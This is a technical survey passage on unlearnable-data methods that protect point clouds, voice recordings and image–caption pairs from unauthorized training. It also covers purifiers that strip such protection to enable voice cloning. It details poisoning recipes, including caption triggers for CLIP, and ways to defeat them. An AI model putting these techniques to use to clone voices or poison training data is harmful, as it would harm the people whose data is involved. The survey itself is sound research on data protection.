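Suppose a network has to tell ellipses from rectangles. All the shapes are 2 units long and 1 unit wide, centred at the origin, with the long axis horizontal. They differ only in outline, so the network has to learn about corners.

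The protector rotates every ellipse by 30° and scales it by 0.8, and rotates every rectangle by 90° and scales it by 0.6. The point (1, 0) moves to (0.69, 0.40) on an ellipse and to (0, 0.6) on a rectangle. The network can now use a much easier feature, the largest horizontal coordinate of any point.

| | Ellipse | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training shapes | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Clean test shapes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

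The rule "ellipse if above 0.5" classifies every training shape correctly. But it labels every clean test shape "ellipse", so it scores 50% on them, the same as guessing.

Real networks behave in much the same way. Wang and colleagues trained PointNet on ModelNet10, a ten-class part of ModelNet40, with one rotation per class. It scored 99.67% on test objects rotated in the same way, 29.85% on clean ones, and 10.68% when each class was given another class's rotation. Rotating each object randomly did no harm (91.52%, against 89.32% for clean data) because this is ordinary augmentation, so poisoning in this domain requires a class-wise change.

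### The Gaussian-mixture theorem

Wang and colleagues also analysed a simplified case with two equally common classes. Each example is a single vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, centred at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. Instead of a network, they use the Bayes classifier, the most accurate rule possible for the data it is fitted to. On clean data, its decision boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres.

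Rotating and scaling each class leaves both classes Gaussian, with different centres and usually different spreads, so the best boundary becomes curved. The theorem gives an upper limit on this new boundary's accuracy on clean data. By the same theorem, for any nonzero $\mu$, some choice of transformations makes the new boundary less accurate on clean data than the best boundary for the clean data.

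This last claim is weak because the clean boundary is by definition the best one for clean data, so any truly different boundary does worse. The proof is meant to show a stronger result, that accuracy falls below one half, but it uses convenient values for two parts of the limit that no single pair of classes can have together.

A simpler argument shows that accuracy can fall below 50%. If a half-turn moves each class's centre to where the other's was, the best boundary stays in place but its sides swap labels. With centres one standard deviation from the boundary, accuracy on clean data falls from 84% to 16%. But none of this covers neural networks, more than two classes, or random rotations within a fixed range, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

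### Measured accuracy

The table gives clean test accuracy in percent, averaged over twelve networks with three training runs each. KITTI contains laser scans taken from a car, here divided into vehicles and people, and ShapeNetPart contains synthetic objects.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean | Rotation | Rotation and scaling | All four transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 10 | 89.61 | 38.50 | 23.61 | 23.19 |
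| ModelNet40 | 40 | 85.89 | 31.17 | 14.09 | 13.36 |
| ShapeNetPart | 16 | 97.46 | 56.89 | 30.70 | 35.02 |
| ScanObjectNN | 15 | 66.91 | 55.87 | 25.35 | 21.70 |
| KITTI | 2 | 98.84 | 55.71 | 47.26 | 57.09 |

On ModelNet40, rotation and scaling lowered accuracy 86% of the way to chance, about as far as error-minimizing noise did on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues did not test error-minimizing or error-maximizing noise, but the results of Zhu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 8.30% with rotation and scaling, 27.67% with feature collision, and 61.95% with the best of the plain image poisons.

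The KITTI average combines widely different results. One network fell to 20.55%, while RIConv++, which is designed to ignore rotation, scored 99.80%. Vehicles and people differ so much in shape that a change of size may have been no easier to learn than shape. This is a problem for the method because street scans are one of its main intended uses.

Wang and colleagues also tested segmentation, in which a network labels every point in a scanned room as wall, chair and so on. Average accuracy across three networks fell from 76.16% to 35.97%, but the accuracy of one of them, SegNN, fell only from 79.00% to 66.41%.

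### Rotation and scale as a budget

These changes are huge when measured like pixel noise. A 60° rotation moves a point one unit from the axis by a full unit, roughly ten times what Zhu and colleagues allowed. The Chamfer distance would also be large for most objects, because the whole surface has moved. But the shape is intact, and someone shown a single rotated chair would probably notice nothing wrong. Since neither measure is much use as a budget here, the budget has to be set by the ranges of angles and scale factors.

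Those ranges can be narrower. With scale factors between 0.75 and 0.8, three networks averaged 31.10% on ModelNet10, compared with 19.28% with the usual range.

Wang and colleagues judge visual quality from pictures of altered objects and do not run a viewing test. A trainer who displayed all the chairs together would see that they lean the same way. The change in size can also matter to honest users. Scaling an object by a factor of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves it with about a fifth to a half of its volume, which is harmless for a synthetic chair but not for a scanned blood vessel or a car whose dimensions someone needs.

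### When the trainer rotates and rescales too

Random rotation and scaling are common augmentations for point clouds, and they alter the features that this poison relies on. The table gives clean test accuracy, in percent, for networks trained on ModelNet40 protected with rotation and scaling. The last column is the average of ten networks, including the three shown.

| Trainer's treatment | PointNet | RIConv++ | PointMLP | Average |
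|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.30 | 10.48 | 10.90 | 14.68 |
| Removing stray points | 9.93 | 6.66 | 15.22 | 14.73 |
| Random jitter of points | 9.64 | 13.27 | 9.09 | 14.88 |
| Random rotation | 10.94 | 12.09 | 20.37 | 19.63 |
| Random scaling | 22.33 | 73.62 | 24.39 | 29.60 |
| Random rotation and scaling | 63.49 | 78.04 | 78.94 | 56.19 |
| Clean data | 86.10 | 85.82 | 87.66 | 84.86 |

Cleaning and jitter have no effect, as expected, because there are no stray points to remove. One augmentation alone also does little for most networks, since they can still identify the class from the other feature. Using both augmentations recovers about 59% of the lost accuracy on average, and nearly all of it for PointMLP. Wang and colleagues consider the poisoning method robust because average accuracy is still 28.67 percentage points below the clean score.

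That reading is generous, because the augmentations in the test were limited. The random rotation used the same angle for all three axes, so it covered only a small part of the possible orientations. The random scaling ranged from 0.8 to 1.25, too narrow to hide the class factors completely. An object with a factor of 0.6 ends up between 0.48 and 0.75 of its original size, and one with 0.8 between 0.64 and 1. Wang and colleagues also give no score for a model trained on clean data with the same augmentations, which might be lower than 84.86%.

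A trainer can also choose a network that ignores either rotation or size. RIConv++, which ignores rotation, scored 75.86% on ModelNet40 against rotation alone, compared with 84.59% on clean data. 3DGCN, which ignores size, scored 88.72% against scaling alone, with no loss of accuracy. Poisons that use both transformations defeat each of these networks, but RIConv++ trained with random scaling recovers to 73.62%.

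It may be even easier to rescale every cloud to a standard size, as Zhu and colleagues do before their experiments. This would cancel the class's scale factor exactly, just as centring cancels a shift. Only the rotation would remain, which RIConv++ handles well. Wang and colleagues do not include rescaling in their robustness tests.

They recommend adding shear and twisting, because nobody has yet built a network that is unaffected by them. With all four transformations on ModelNet10, four networks averaged 24.45% accuracy. Applying all four at random during training raised this to 48.46%, still far below the 91.14% reached with clean data. This protects the data better, but shear and twisting change the object's shape, and preserving shape is the main advantage of rotation.

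### Undoing the protection

Most unlearnable data is equally useless to people whom the owner wants to help. Here the owner can send them the matrices. An authorized user divides by the scale factor and applies the reverse rotation, which is the transpose of the rotation matrix:

$$x=\frac{1}{\lambda_c}R_c^{\top}x'$$

In the example, this moves the rectangle's point (0, 0.6) back to (1, 0). The key has four numbers per class (three angles and a scale factor), so 160 numbers are enough to restore all 40 classes of ModelNet40. With per-point noise, the key would be as large as the dataset. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on the restored data did about as well as those trained on the original.

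Such a small key is also easier to guess. All chairs share one rotation and one scale factor, so a trainer with a few unprotected chairs could estimate both by aligning them with the protected ones. Nobody seems to have tested this or published any other attack designed for these transformations.

Later work has other goals. *VoxShield* (2026) protects three-dimensional medical datasets made of image slices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Privacy Protection with Utility Preservation for 3D Point Clouds*, hide what an object is but still let others train on the altered data. Their invertible network turns an object of one class into a plausible object of another, and an authorized user can reverse the process.

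The owner of a scan can use class-wise rotation and scaling to make it a poor training example, but anyone with an existing classifier can usually still tell what it shows. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, four networks trained on clean data still recognized 67.73% of the protected ModelNet10 test objects.

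## Speech synthesis and voice cloning since 2024

A text-to-speech model generates audio of a voice reading a given text. To clone a voice, a trainer usually takes a model already trained on many hours of other people's speech and fine-tunes it on a few minutes of the target's voice. Some newer models can copy a voice from one short reference clip without fine-tuning, which researchers call zero-shot cloning.

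Like image generators, speech generators have no class labels, and the correct output for a recording is the recording itself. The protector can try to make the clone sound unlike the person, or unlike speech at all.

Speaker similarity and word error rate correspond to these aims. Speaker similarity is the cosine similarity between the voiceprints of the clone and the real person. Word error rate measures how much a speech recognizer's transcript of the clone differs from the intended text. Extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.

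### One distance in place of many losses

A speech generator's training loss is a sum of several terms. VITS, a widely used text-to-speech model, has five, and BERT-VITS2, a newer relative, has eight. The reconstruction loss in VITS compares the mel-spectrograms of the output and the real recording, which give the strength of each frequency band at each moment. Another term concerns how long each sound lasts, and a third ties the model's internal representation of the audio to the text. The other two come from a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated speech from real speech.

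In *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give several reasons not to make error-minimizing noise by lowering the sum of all the loss terms. The duration term depends on the text, which the protector can't change. Some terms exist only in some models, so noise that lowers them may not transfer. Lowering the remaining terms can also require conflicting changes to the noise.

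They therefore keep a surrogate generator $G$ fixed and lower only the reconstruction loss, a method they call Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP):

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\text{mel}(x)-\text{mel}(\hat x)\big\|_1,\qquad \hat x=G(x+\delta,\,t)$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $t$ is its text and $\hat x$ is the generator's output. Of the VITS loss terms, tested one at a time, this one gave the strongest protection. The discriminator terms also worked well, but GlowTTS, another common generator, doesn't have them.

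*SafeSpeech* (2025) is a follow-up from largely the same team, including both HiddenSpeaker authors. It uses the same distance but compares the output with the protected recording instead of the original. This is closer to what a trainer's model will do, since the trainer has only the protected version. In a test on BERT-VITS2, adjusting the noise reduced this term from 98.8 to 16.7 and barely changed the others.

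Using one term takes 4.0 seconds per clip instead of 10.3, but it improves protection only moderately. In *SafeSpeech*, it raised the word error rate of four generators by 9 to 23 points more than full-loss noise did. In the 2024 experiments on LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings, full-loss noise had already raised one generator's rate from 21.9% to 99.7%. POP raised it to 127.3%, but the speech was unusable in either case. The difference was more meaningful on CMU ARCTIC, a set of short sentences read by 18 people, where the rate was 59.3% with full-loss noise and 97.7% with POP. The reconstruction term was the largest of the eight and the easiest to lower, so it probably drives much of the full-loss noise as well.

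The position of the noise made a larger difference. VITS trains on short random segments of each recording, but POP computes noise for one fixed segment, and most of the 2024 experiments also trained on that segment. Zhang and colleagues tested training on fixed segments and on random ones, using 16 minutes of one person's speech.

| Training data for VITS | Seconds per clip to make | Word error rate, fixed segment (%) | Word error rate, random segments (%) |
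|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| Full-loss noise | 2.2 | 97.0 | 57.0 |
| POP | 1.9 | 109.6 | 63.0 |
| POP on the whole recording | 7.1 | 84.7 | 89.9 |

This model is normally trained on random segments, so the figures for random segments are the better guide. Covering the whole recording restores most of the protection but takes about four times as much computation. Time shifts weakened error-minimizing noise in brain recordings for the same reason.

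### Pulling the output towards noise

With the reconstruction term alone, the SafeSpeech team could still make out some words in the cloned speech if they listened closely. They added a term that pulls the surrogate's output towards random noise $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}=D_{KL}\big(\text{mel}(\hat x),\,\text{mel}(z)\big)+\big\|\text{mel}(\hat x)-\text{mel}(z)\big\|_1$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The second is the same spectrogram distance as before, but measured to the noise. The full objective, which the team calls Speech Perturbative Concealment (SPEC), is

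$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPEC}}=\big\|\text{mel}(x+\delta)-\text{mel}(\hat x)\big\|_1+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

The two terms conflict because an output can't match both clear speech and random noise. The optimizer can reconcile them only by finding a perturbation that makes the surrogate treat the recording as close to noise. SPEC is only partly an error-minimizing method, because the noise term, which has ten times the weight, lowers the distance to a target that isn't in the trainer's loss.

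The VITS model in these experiments learned something from the protected recordings that damaged its existing ability to speak, so the team's description of the aim as leaving the model "nothing" to learn doesn't fit the results well. The model had already learned to speak from another person's recordings. If it had learned nothing from the protected clips, it should have kept speaking clearly in its old voice, but its output became mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues observed the same with POP, and listeners rated the results 0.13 out of 5, compared with 3.68 after clean training.

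### Both families at the same limit

*SafeSpeech* directly compares error-minimizing and error-maximizing perturbations on speech generators, with both limited to 8/255. The team made the perturbations with BERT-VITS2 and fine-tuned five generators on the perturbed speech. The LibriTTS data was about ten minutes of one person's speech, with four fifths used for training. The table gives the results for BERT-VITS2.

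| Training data | LibriTTS, word error rate (%) | LibriTTS, similarity | ARCTIC, word error rate (%) | ARCTIC, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.0 | 0.604 | 21.7 | 0.658 |
| Random noise | 27.7 | 0.472 | 26.3 | 0.570 |
| Error-maximizing | 57.7 | 0.322 | 37.9 | 0.398 |
| Error-minimizing | 59.0 | 0.286 | 46.6 | 0.365 |
| SPEC | 99.6 | 0.204 | 80.3 | 0.273 |

Even real LibriTTS recordings have a word error rate of 15.8%, because the recognizer makes mistakes of its own.

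BERT-VITS2 had a similarity score of 0.049 before any fine-tuning on the target, so the effect of each type of noise should be measured against the 0.555 that clean training added. Random noise removed 24% of that gain, error-maximizing noise 51%, error-minimizing noise 57% and SPEC 72%. On CIFAR-10, error-minimizing perturbations did more damage than they did here, and random noise did almost none. Random noise probably does more damage in speech synthesis because a generator learns to reproduce the noise in its training recordings, while a classifier can ignore it. Image generators were also sensitive to random noise.

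Error-minimizing noise gave lower similarity than error-maximizing noise in eight of the ten combinations of generator and dataset, and a higher word error rate in seven. For point clouds, error-maximizing noise was stronger. The difference may arise because a speech generator has no class labels for the error-maximizing poison to confuse. To save computation, the error-minimizing version computed noise for a fragment and spread it over the whole recording, so a fuller version might have done better.

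AntiFake, an earlier protection against zero-shot cloning, changes a recording so that its voiceprint moves towards another person's. On LibriTTS it gave lower similarity than both standard poisons for all five generators, including 0.254 for BERT-VITS2. The team ran AntiFake with its released settings, not at the 8/255 limit, so the methods weren't compared at equal perturbation size. But the result suggests that giving the model a wrong voice to learn may work better than raising or lowering its loss.

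The ARCTIC results are weaker throughout. *SafeSpeech* counts a clone as successful if its similarity exceeds 0.25, and average similarity under SPEC stayed above this for two of the five generators. BERT-VITS2 scored 0.273, though its speech was mostly unintelligible. StyleTTS2 scored 0.267, and its speech was fairly clear, with a word error rate of only 17.0%.

The threshold is uncertain, and a protector can't know which one a bank's voice check will use. *VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, 2026) set a threshold of 0.419 for the same type of speaker network, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections were equally frequent on its own recordings. Every optimized poison in the table keeps the average clone below that threshold, and only random noise fails.

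### Whether listeners can hear it

A limit of 8/255 lets each value in a waveform that runs from −1 to 1 change by up to 0.031. That is about six times HiddenSpeaker's limit and not far below the average amplitude of the speech in those experiments. The limit alone would therefore allow noise almost as loud as a quiet speaker, so it is a poor measure of what people will hear.

The measured noise was quieter than that. SPEC had a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.0 dB, so the noise had about 16% of the speech's amplitude. Adding two optional penalties, much like HiddenSpeaker's, raised the ratio to 17.8 dB, or 13% of the amplitude, which is still nearly three times HiddenSpeaker's relative level. The penalties also reduced the word error rate to 84.7% and raised similarity to 0.223. The 99.6% in the table therefore seems to come from the louder version, without the penalties.

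Eighty listeners rated the naturalness of protected recordings at 3.19 out of 5, where 3 meant understandable speech with audible noise and delays. They gave unaltered recordings 4.76 for quality. Almost all of them (98.3%) thought that a protected recording and its original came from the same person. The team wanted noise that was "imperceptible or at least perceptually acceptable", and these scores support only the weaker description.

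Lowering the limit makes the noise quieter but removes much of the protection. The table gives speaker similarity for BERT-VITS2 on LibriTTS at three limits.

| Noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.584 | 0.472 | 0.433 |
| Error-maximizing | 0.403 | 0.322 | 0.205 |
| Error-minimizing | 0.342 | 0.286 | 0.206 |
| SPEC | 0.302 | 0.204 | 0.093 |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, even SPEC leaves the average clone above the team's threshold. The two standard poisons bring it below the threshold only at 16/255, where the difference between them disappears.

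The team also tried protecting live speech by playing the noise from a loudspeaker in the room. After recording a few seconds of speech, the system took about 11 seconds to compute a perturbation, which it then played continuously. When the noise was played at 50 decibels, three zero-shot models failed to clone the voice from a phone recording. The room had measured 22 decibels before the test, so everyone present would hear the noise clearly.

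### Denoising, retraining and other recordings

A trainer who hears hiss in a recording will probably try to remove it. The SafeSpeech team tested several treatments on recordings protected with SPEC, again with BERT-VITS2 on LibriTTS. Spectral gating is a traditional method that silences frequency bands when they fall below an estimated noise level. Demucs is a neural network that separates speech from background sound. AudioPure adds a little random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove both that noise and the perturbation. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into clean speech step by step.

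| Trainer's treatment | Word error rate (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 0.204 |
| MP3 compression | 93.5 | 0.261 |
| AudioPure | 85.7 | 0.227 |
| Spectral gating | 69.3 | 0.233 |
| Demucs | 57.3 | 0.284 |
| Adversarial training | 82.5 | 0.188 |
| Clean data, no treatment | 24.0 | 0.604 |

Demucs recovered more than half of the lost clarity but only a fifth of the lost similarity. The team attributes the smaller gain in similarity to denoising, which also removes some of the detail that makes a voice recognizable. That is plausible, but they didn't train on clean recordings denoised with Demucs, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from SPEC and how much from Demucs.

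The adversarial training result also lacks a clean control. Adversarial training largely undid both poisons on images, but here it barely helped when the trainer's perturbation radius was 8/255, equal to the protector's limit. With a radius of 16/255, the word error rate rose to 113%. A radius that large may ruin a speech generator whatever data it trains on, so without a clean control we can't tell whether the poisons contributed to the increase.

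To test partial coverage, the team fine-tuned a model on five people's recordings but protected only one person's clips (108 of 738). The clone of the protected person had a word error rate of 108.3% and a similarity of 0.221, compared with 16.5% and 0.686 for the other four. As with the protected faces in the 2021 experiments, protecting all of one person's data was enough to keep the model from learning that person, and it did not make the results for the others worse.

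The team then continued training the model on clean recordings of five new people. Speech in the protected person's slot became much clearer, with a word error rate of 37.1%, but its similarity to that person's voice fell to 0.126 because the new voices had overwritten the old one.

Neither experiment covers the most likely gap in protection, a few unprotected recordings of the same person. Most people who start protecting their voice will already have some online. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 zero-shot models in *RVCBench* and found that similarity to the target rose quickly as the reference clip grew to about 8 to 12 seconds, then levelled off. One unprotected clip of that length may therefore be enough to clone a voice, however well the other recordings are protected.

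SPEC works against zero-shot cloning when every available clip is protected, although the team designed it to counter fine-tuning. With a protected reference clip, similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094 for F5-TTS. FishSpeech was the most resistant model, but its similarity still fell to 0.301.

### Purifiers built for protected voices

Ordinary denoisers were not designed to remove this kind of noise. Since 2025, several independent groups have tested protected recordings against purifiers, which are models that try to reconstruct the original audio.

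In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested existing purifiers, which other researchers had made for speech classifiers, on three protections against zero-shot cloning, including AntiFake. The purifiers removed much of the perturbation but also made different people's voices more alike, which made the clones worse. Fan and colleagues therefore added a refinement stage. After a diffusion model cleans the recording, a second model restores its detail, guided by the typical spectrum of each speech sound in the transcript.

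Fan and colleagues trained the second model, which repairs purified speech, without any protected recordings. Purification makes clean and protected recordings look alike, so a model that learns to repair purified clean speech can also repair purified protected speech. A cloner can therefore prepare the attack without knowing which protection the target will use. Fan and colleagues also found that even with full access to the purifier's gradients, the protector still had difficulty making noise that survived purification.

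*TTS-Guard* (2026) reports that purification reduced AntiFake's effective protection rate from 0.97 to 0.41. *TTS-Guard* proposes a competing use of perturbations, to identify stolen speech models, so its comparison may favour its own method. But a drop of that size is consistent with the conclusion of Fan and colleagues.

AntiFake targets cloning from a reference clip, so it isn't unlearnable data in the sense of the 2021 methods. *VocalBridge* is a more direct test, since it attacks five protections, including POP and SafeSpeech. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues trained their purifier on pairs of clean and protected recordings from people other than the target. An attacker could realistically make such pairs, because the SafeSpeech code is public and anyone can use it to protect a clean recording. The purifier compresses each recording with a neural audio codec, then learns to map the compressed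 protected version to the compressed clean one.

Abbasihafshejani and colleagues tested the purifier on 93 people who were not in its training data, using six cloning tools and three speaker-verification systems. It restored more speaker identity than four earlier purifiers, including the one by Fan and colleagues. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues conclude that current perturbation-based protections are fragile. The cloning tools mostly copy a voice from a reference clip (zero-shot cloning), so the tests provide less evidence about fine-tuning. However, a purifier that restores a recording well enough for zero-shot cloning should also make it better training data.

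*RVCBench* looks more favourable to the protector. Among the protections it tested, SafeSpeech and SPEC disrupted cloning the most across its 18 models. Denoising with Demucs helped the cloner only slightly, and in most cases the clones were still less natural and less similar to the speaker than those made from clean references. This result is consistent with *VocalBridge*, because Demucs is a general denoiser that wasn't trained on the perturbations. Together, the two studies suggest that SafeSpeech remains effective against a cloner who uses standard tools, but is much less effective against one who trains a purifier to remove its perturbations.

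*Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes a faster way to make perturbations that protect speech against voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Common purification operations weakened the protection but did not reliably remove it. A purifier trained on examples of speech protected by this method would be a harder test.

### Accepting audible noise

In *SceneGuard*, Sang and Liu (2025) use audible noise instead of imperceptible noise. They argue that compression and denoising programs remove faint perturbations because they are built to discard sounds too faint to matter. Listeners expect background noise in everyday recordings, so a protector could add airport noise to a recording made in an airport.

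A classifier first identifies the scene. The program then picks a matching noise clip $n$ from a library of 50,000 and mixes it into the speech $x$:

$$x'(t)=x(t)+\gamma\,m(t)\,n(t)$$

The strength $\gamma$ sets the overall loudness, and the mask $m(t)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise to add at each moment. The program adjusts both to lower the similarity between the voiceprints of $x'$ and $x$. It keeps the signal-to-noise ratio between 10 and 20 dB, so the noise has between 10% and 32% of the amplitude of the speech. SPEC's perturbation, which its makers call imperceptible, is within this range at 16 dB, so scene noise isn't necessarily louder. Scene noise is also easier than hiss to attribute to the recording's surroundings.

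Sang and Liu's main result is that their protected recordings have a similarity of 0.945 to the clean ones, a 5.5% fall from the 1.000 of a clean recording compared with itself. Mixing in the scene noise without optimization lowered similarity by 2.8%, and plain Gaussian noise lowered it by 3.2%. They present their method as protection against a trainer who fine-tunes a speech model, but they did not train one because of the computation required.

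This measure is weak evidence about cloning. SafeSpeech reported the same comparison to show that protection had left the speaker recognizable, with a score of 0.859. By SceneGuard's standard, that lower score would count as better protection, even though no model had yet trained on the voice. A similarity of 0.945 is also far above any threshold for deciding that two recordings come from the same person.

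Sang and Liu tested zero-shot cloning, and the effect was small. Average similarity fell from 0.618 to 0.588, and the share of clones scoring above 0.7 fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. Those percentages could come from as few as 15 clones per condition, in which case the drop is from three clones to two.

Sang and Liu also report that common audio processing strengthens the protection. Similarity to the clean recording fell to 0.745 after spectral subtraction, a simple form of denoising, and to 0.688 after downsampling to 8 kHz. But these operations damage any voice recording, and Sang and Liu did not apply them to unprotected speech for comparison. They call the quality of the protected speech acceptable, although it scored 2.03 on a standard measure for which they count 3 or more as good.

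Their central claim is that a program can't easily separate scene noise from speech. They did not test it against a network such as Demucs, which separates speech from this kind of background, although that is the obvious test. They mention scene-aware source separation only as something a determined attacker might develop.

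## Models trained on images with text, 2024–2026

CLIP, an image–text model from OpenAI, trains on pictures and their captions, without class labels, like the speech generators. One network turns each picture into an embedding, and a second does the same for each caption. Contrastive training pulls a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. The trained model can find the picture that best fits a phrase, or classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. It can also learn which name belongs to which face, because people often post photographs with names attached.

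### Pairs in place of labels

In each training step, CLIP compares all the pictures in a batch of $N$ pairs with all the captions. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) describes the standard loss, which for pictures is

$$\mathcal{L}_{v\to t}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle v_i,t_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i,t_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $v_i$ and $t_i$ are the embeddings of picture $i$ and its caption, and their inner product is high when they are similar. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The full loss adds the same expression with pictures and captions swapped. In a batch of 128 pairs, a model that guesses uniformly gives the right caption a probability of 1/128, so its loss is 4.85 in each direction.

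A poison for a classifier benefits from having many images with the same label. In CIFAR-10, for example, one faint pattern can mark all 5,000 training images labelled "cat". Captions are nearly all different, so no large group of images can share a pattern, which rules out class-wise poisons. Class-targeted error maximization is also hard to apply, because there is no natural choice of wrong caption.

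A protector can still compute separate noise for each image, but the captions stay clean. The text network can tell clean captions apart only by their words, so it keeps learning from them. To work as a shortcut, the noise would have to reflect each caption's content, and such noise is much harder for a model to learn than one pattern per class.

### Noise in the picture, a trigger in the caption

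Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, tried both standard poisons on image–caption pairs and judged them too weak. Their own method, Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM), also puts a few extra words, called a trigger, in front of each caption. It extends the min-min problem to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ s_i}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(f_\theta;\ x_i+\delta_i,\ s_i\oplus c_i\big)$$

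where $c_i$ is the caption of picture $x_i$, $s_i$ is the trigger, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. The intended shortcut runs from the noise to the trigger, so that a model can match the pairs without looking at the picture's content or reading the caption.

The program starts with triggers made of repeated words such as "the" and alternates between three steps:

1. It trains a surrogate CLIP model on the altered pairs.
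2. It adjusts the pixels to lower the loss, after shuffling the captions in the batch. Each picture then goes with its own trigger but another picture's caption, so the noise has to match the trigger.
3. It ranks replacement words for the trigger by their gradients, as in the search for text classifiers, and keeps the combination that gives the lowest actual loss.

It stops when the loss falls below 0.01, which means the surrogate picks the right partner with a probability of about 99%.

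Each pixel can change by at most 8/255, the usual limit. The text trigger is three or five tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and readers will notice it. One altered caption reads "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs in the snow". When Liu and colleagues allowed only words that were plausible according to the language model BERT, the caption began "There he saw" instead. These more natural triggers protected the data somewhat less well.

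### Retrieval after training from scratch

The main experiments used three collections of photographs, with five captions per photograph. The training sets had 6,000 photographs for Flickr8K, 29,000 for Flickr30K and 82,783 for MS-COCO. The table shows the percentage of clean test photographs for which a model trained from scratch ranked a correct caption among its top ten.

| Training data | Flickr8K | Flickr30K | MS-COCO |
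|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.7 | 46.5 | 65.1 |
| Error-maximizing noise, images only | 12.9 | 36.7 | 63.8 |
| Error-minimizing noise, images only | 13.8 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| MEM, three tokens | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| MEM, five tokens | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Random guessing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Error-maximizing noise had almost no effect on MS-COCO. Liu and colleagues explain that the noise pushes each image away from its own caption, and because captions vary so much, the pushes go in many directions and form no pattern. Fowl and colleagues' untargeted poison had a similar weakness on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

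Error-minimizing noise, however, became more effective as the dataset grew, and on MS-COCO it matched the three-token version of MEM by this measure. Liu and colleagues attribute this to captions lying closer together in a larger dataset. The trigger still helped by another measure, the median rank of the correct caption, which was 1,213 with image noise alone, 1,883 with MEM's five-token trigger and 3,419 with guessing. But the case for altering captions is strongest on the small datasets, and real CLIP models train on hundreds of millions of pairs.

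The paper's abstract describes retrieval after protection as "nearly half of random guessing". This refers to median rank, where higher is worse, so the poisoned models still beat guessing and had learned a little.

The embeddings support the explanation that a model trained on MEM's data learns a shortcut, matching the marks and ignoring what the pictures show. In a clean model, several transformed copies of a photograph and its various captions lie close together. In a model trained on MEM's data, each altered picture lies near its own altered caption, but the copies of the same photograph are scattered.

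MEM also works on image networks other than the ResNet-50 used in the surrogate. With ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (which processes a picture as a sequence of patches), the median rank on Flickr30K rose from 9 to 343. The paper reports these results as coming from the three-token trigger, but the ResNet-50 figures listed with them for the two Flickr datasets are those of the five-token version.

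*SoK* lists one other error-minimizing poison for image–text data, T2UE.

### Fine-tuning on faces and new names

Few people train a CLIP model from scratch when they can download one, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released models on PubFig, a collection of 58,797 photographs of 200 public figures. The models could already identify many of these people, so Liu and colleagues gave everyone a new name. They made the perturbations with a pretrained ResNet-50 version of CLIP and measured how often the correct name appeared in the top ten for a test photograph. The table gives the results in percent.

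| Training data | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot level) | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Clean | 80.7 | 85.3 | 94.0 |
| MEM, three tokens | 6.7 | 6.0 | 93.3 |
| MEM, five tokens | 8.7 | 12.7 | 91.3 |

The two ResNets learned almost none of the new names, while ViT-B/32 learned nearly all of them. ViT-B/32 lost only one to three points, which is hardly any protection, though Liu and colleagues call it "reduced". The same kind of network had been easy to poison when it was trained from scratch, so the protection probably failed because of what the model learned in pretraining, perhaps combined with its different design.

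Liu and colleagues did not test cropping, compression, paraphrasing or partial coverage. They acknowledge that a trainer might remove a meaningless trigger. Since the trigger always comes at the start of the caption, deleting the first few words of every caption would remove it.

### Why pretraining weakens the shortcut

The pretraining problem also exists without captions. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its output layer for CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned all its parameters on poisoned images. With a new output layer, the network starts at about chance, so 10% is still the right baseline. The table compares the clean test accuracy, in percent, of pretrained and randomly initialized networks. When trained on clean data, the pretrained network reached 84.10%.

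| Poison, at 8/255 | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing (Huang and colleagues) | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Robust error-minimizing (Fu and colleagues) | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Random patches, one cluster per class (Yu and colleagues) | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues) | 10.18 | 14.40 |

On CIFAR-100, error-minimizing perturbations had almost no effect on the pretrained network, which scored 55.53% compared with 55.73% on clean data. The comparison does not include Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing poison.

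This is probably because a pretrained network already has features that distinguish dogs from cats and only has to connect those features to the new labels, so the shortcut is no longer much easier to learn than the content.

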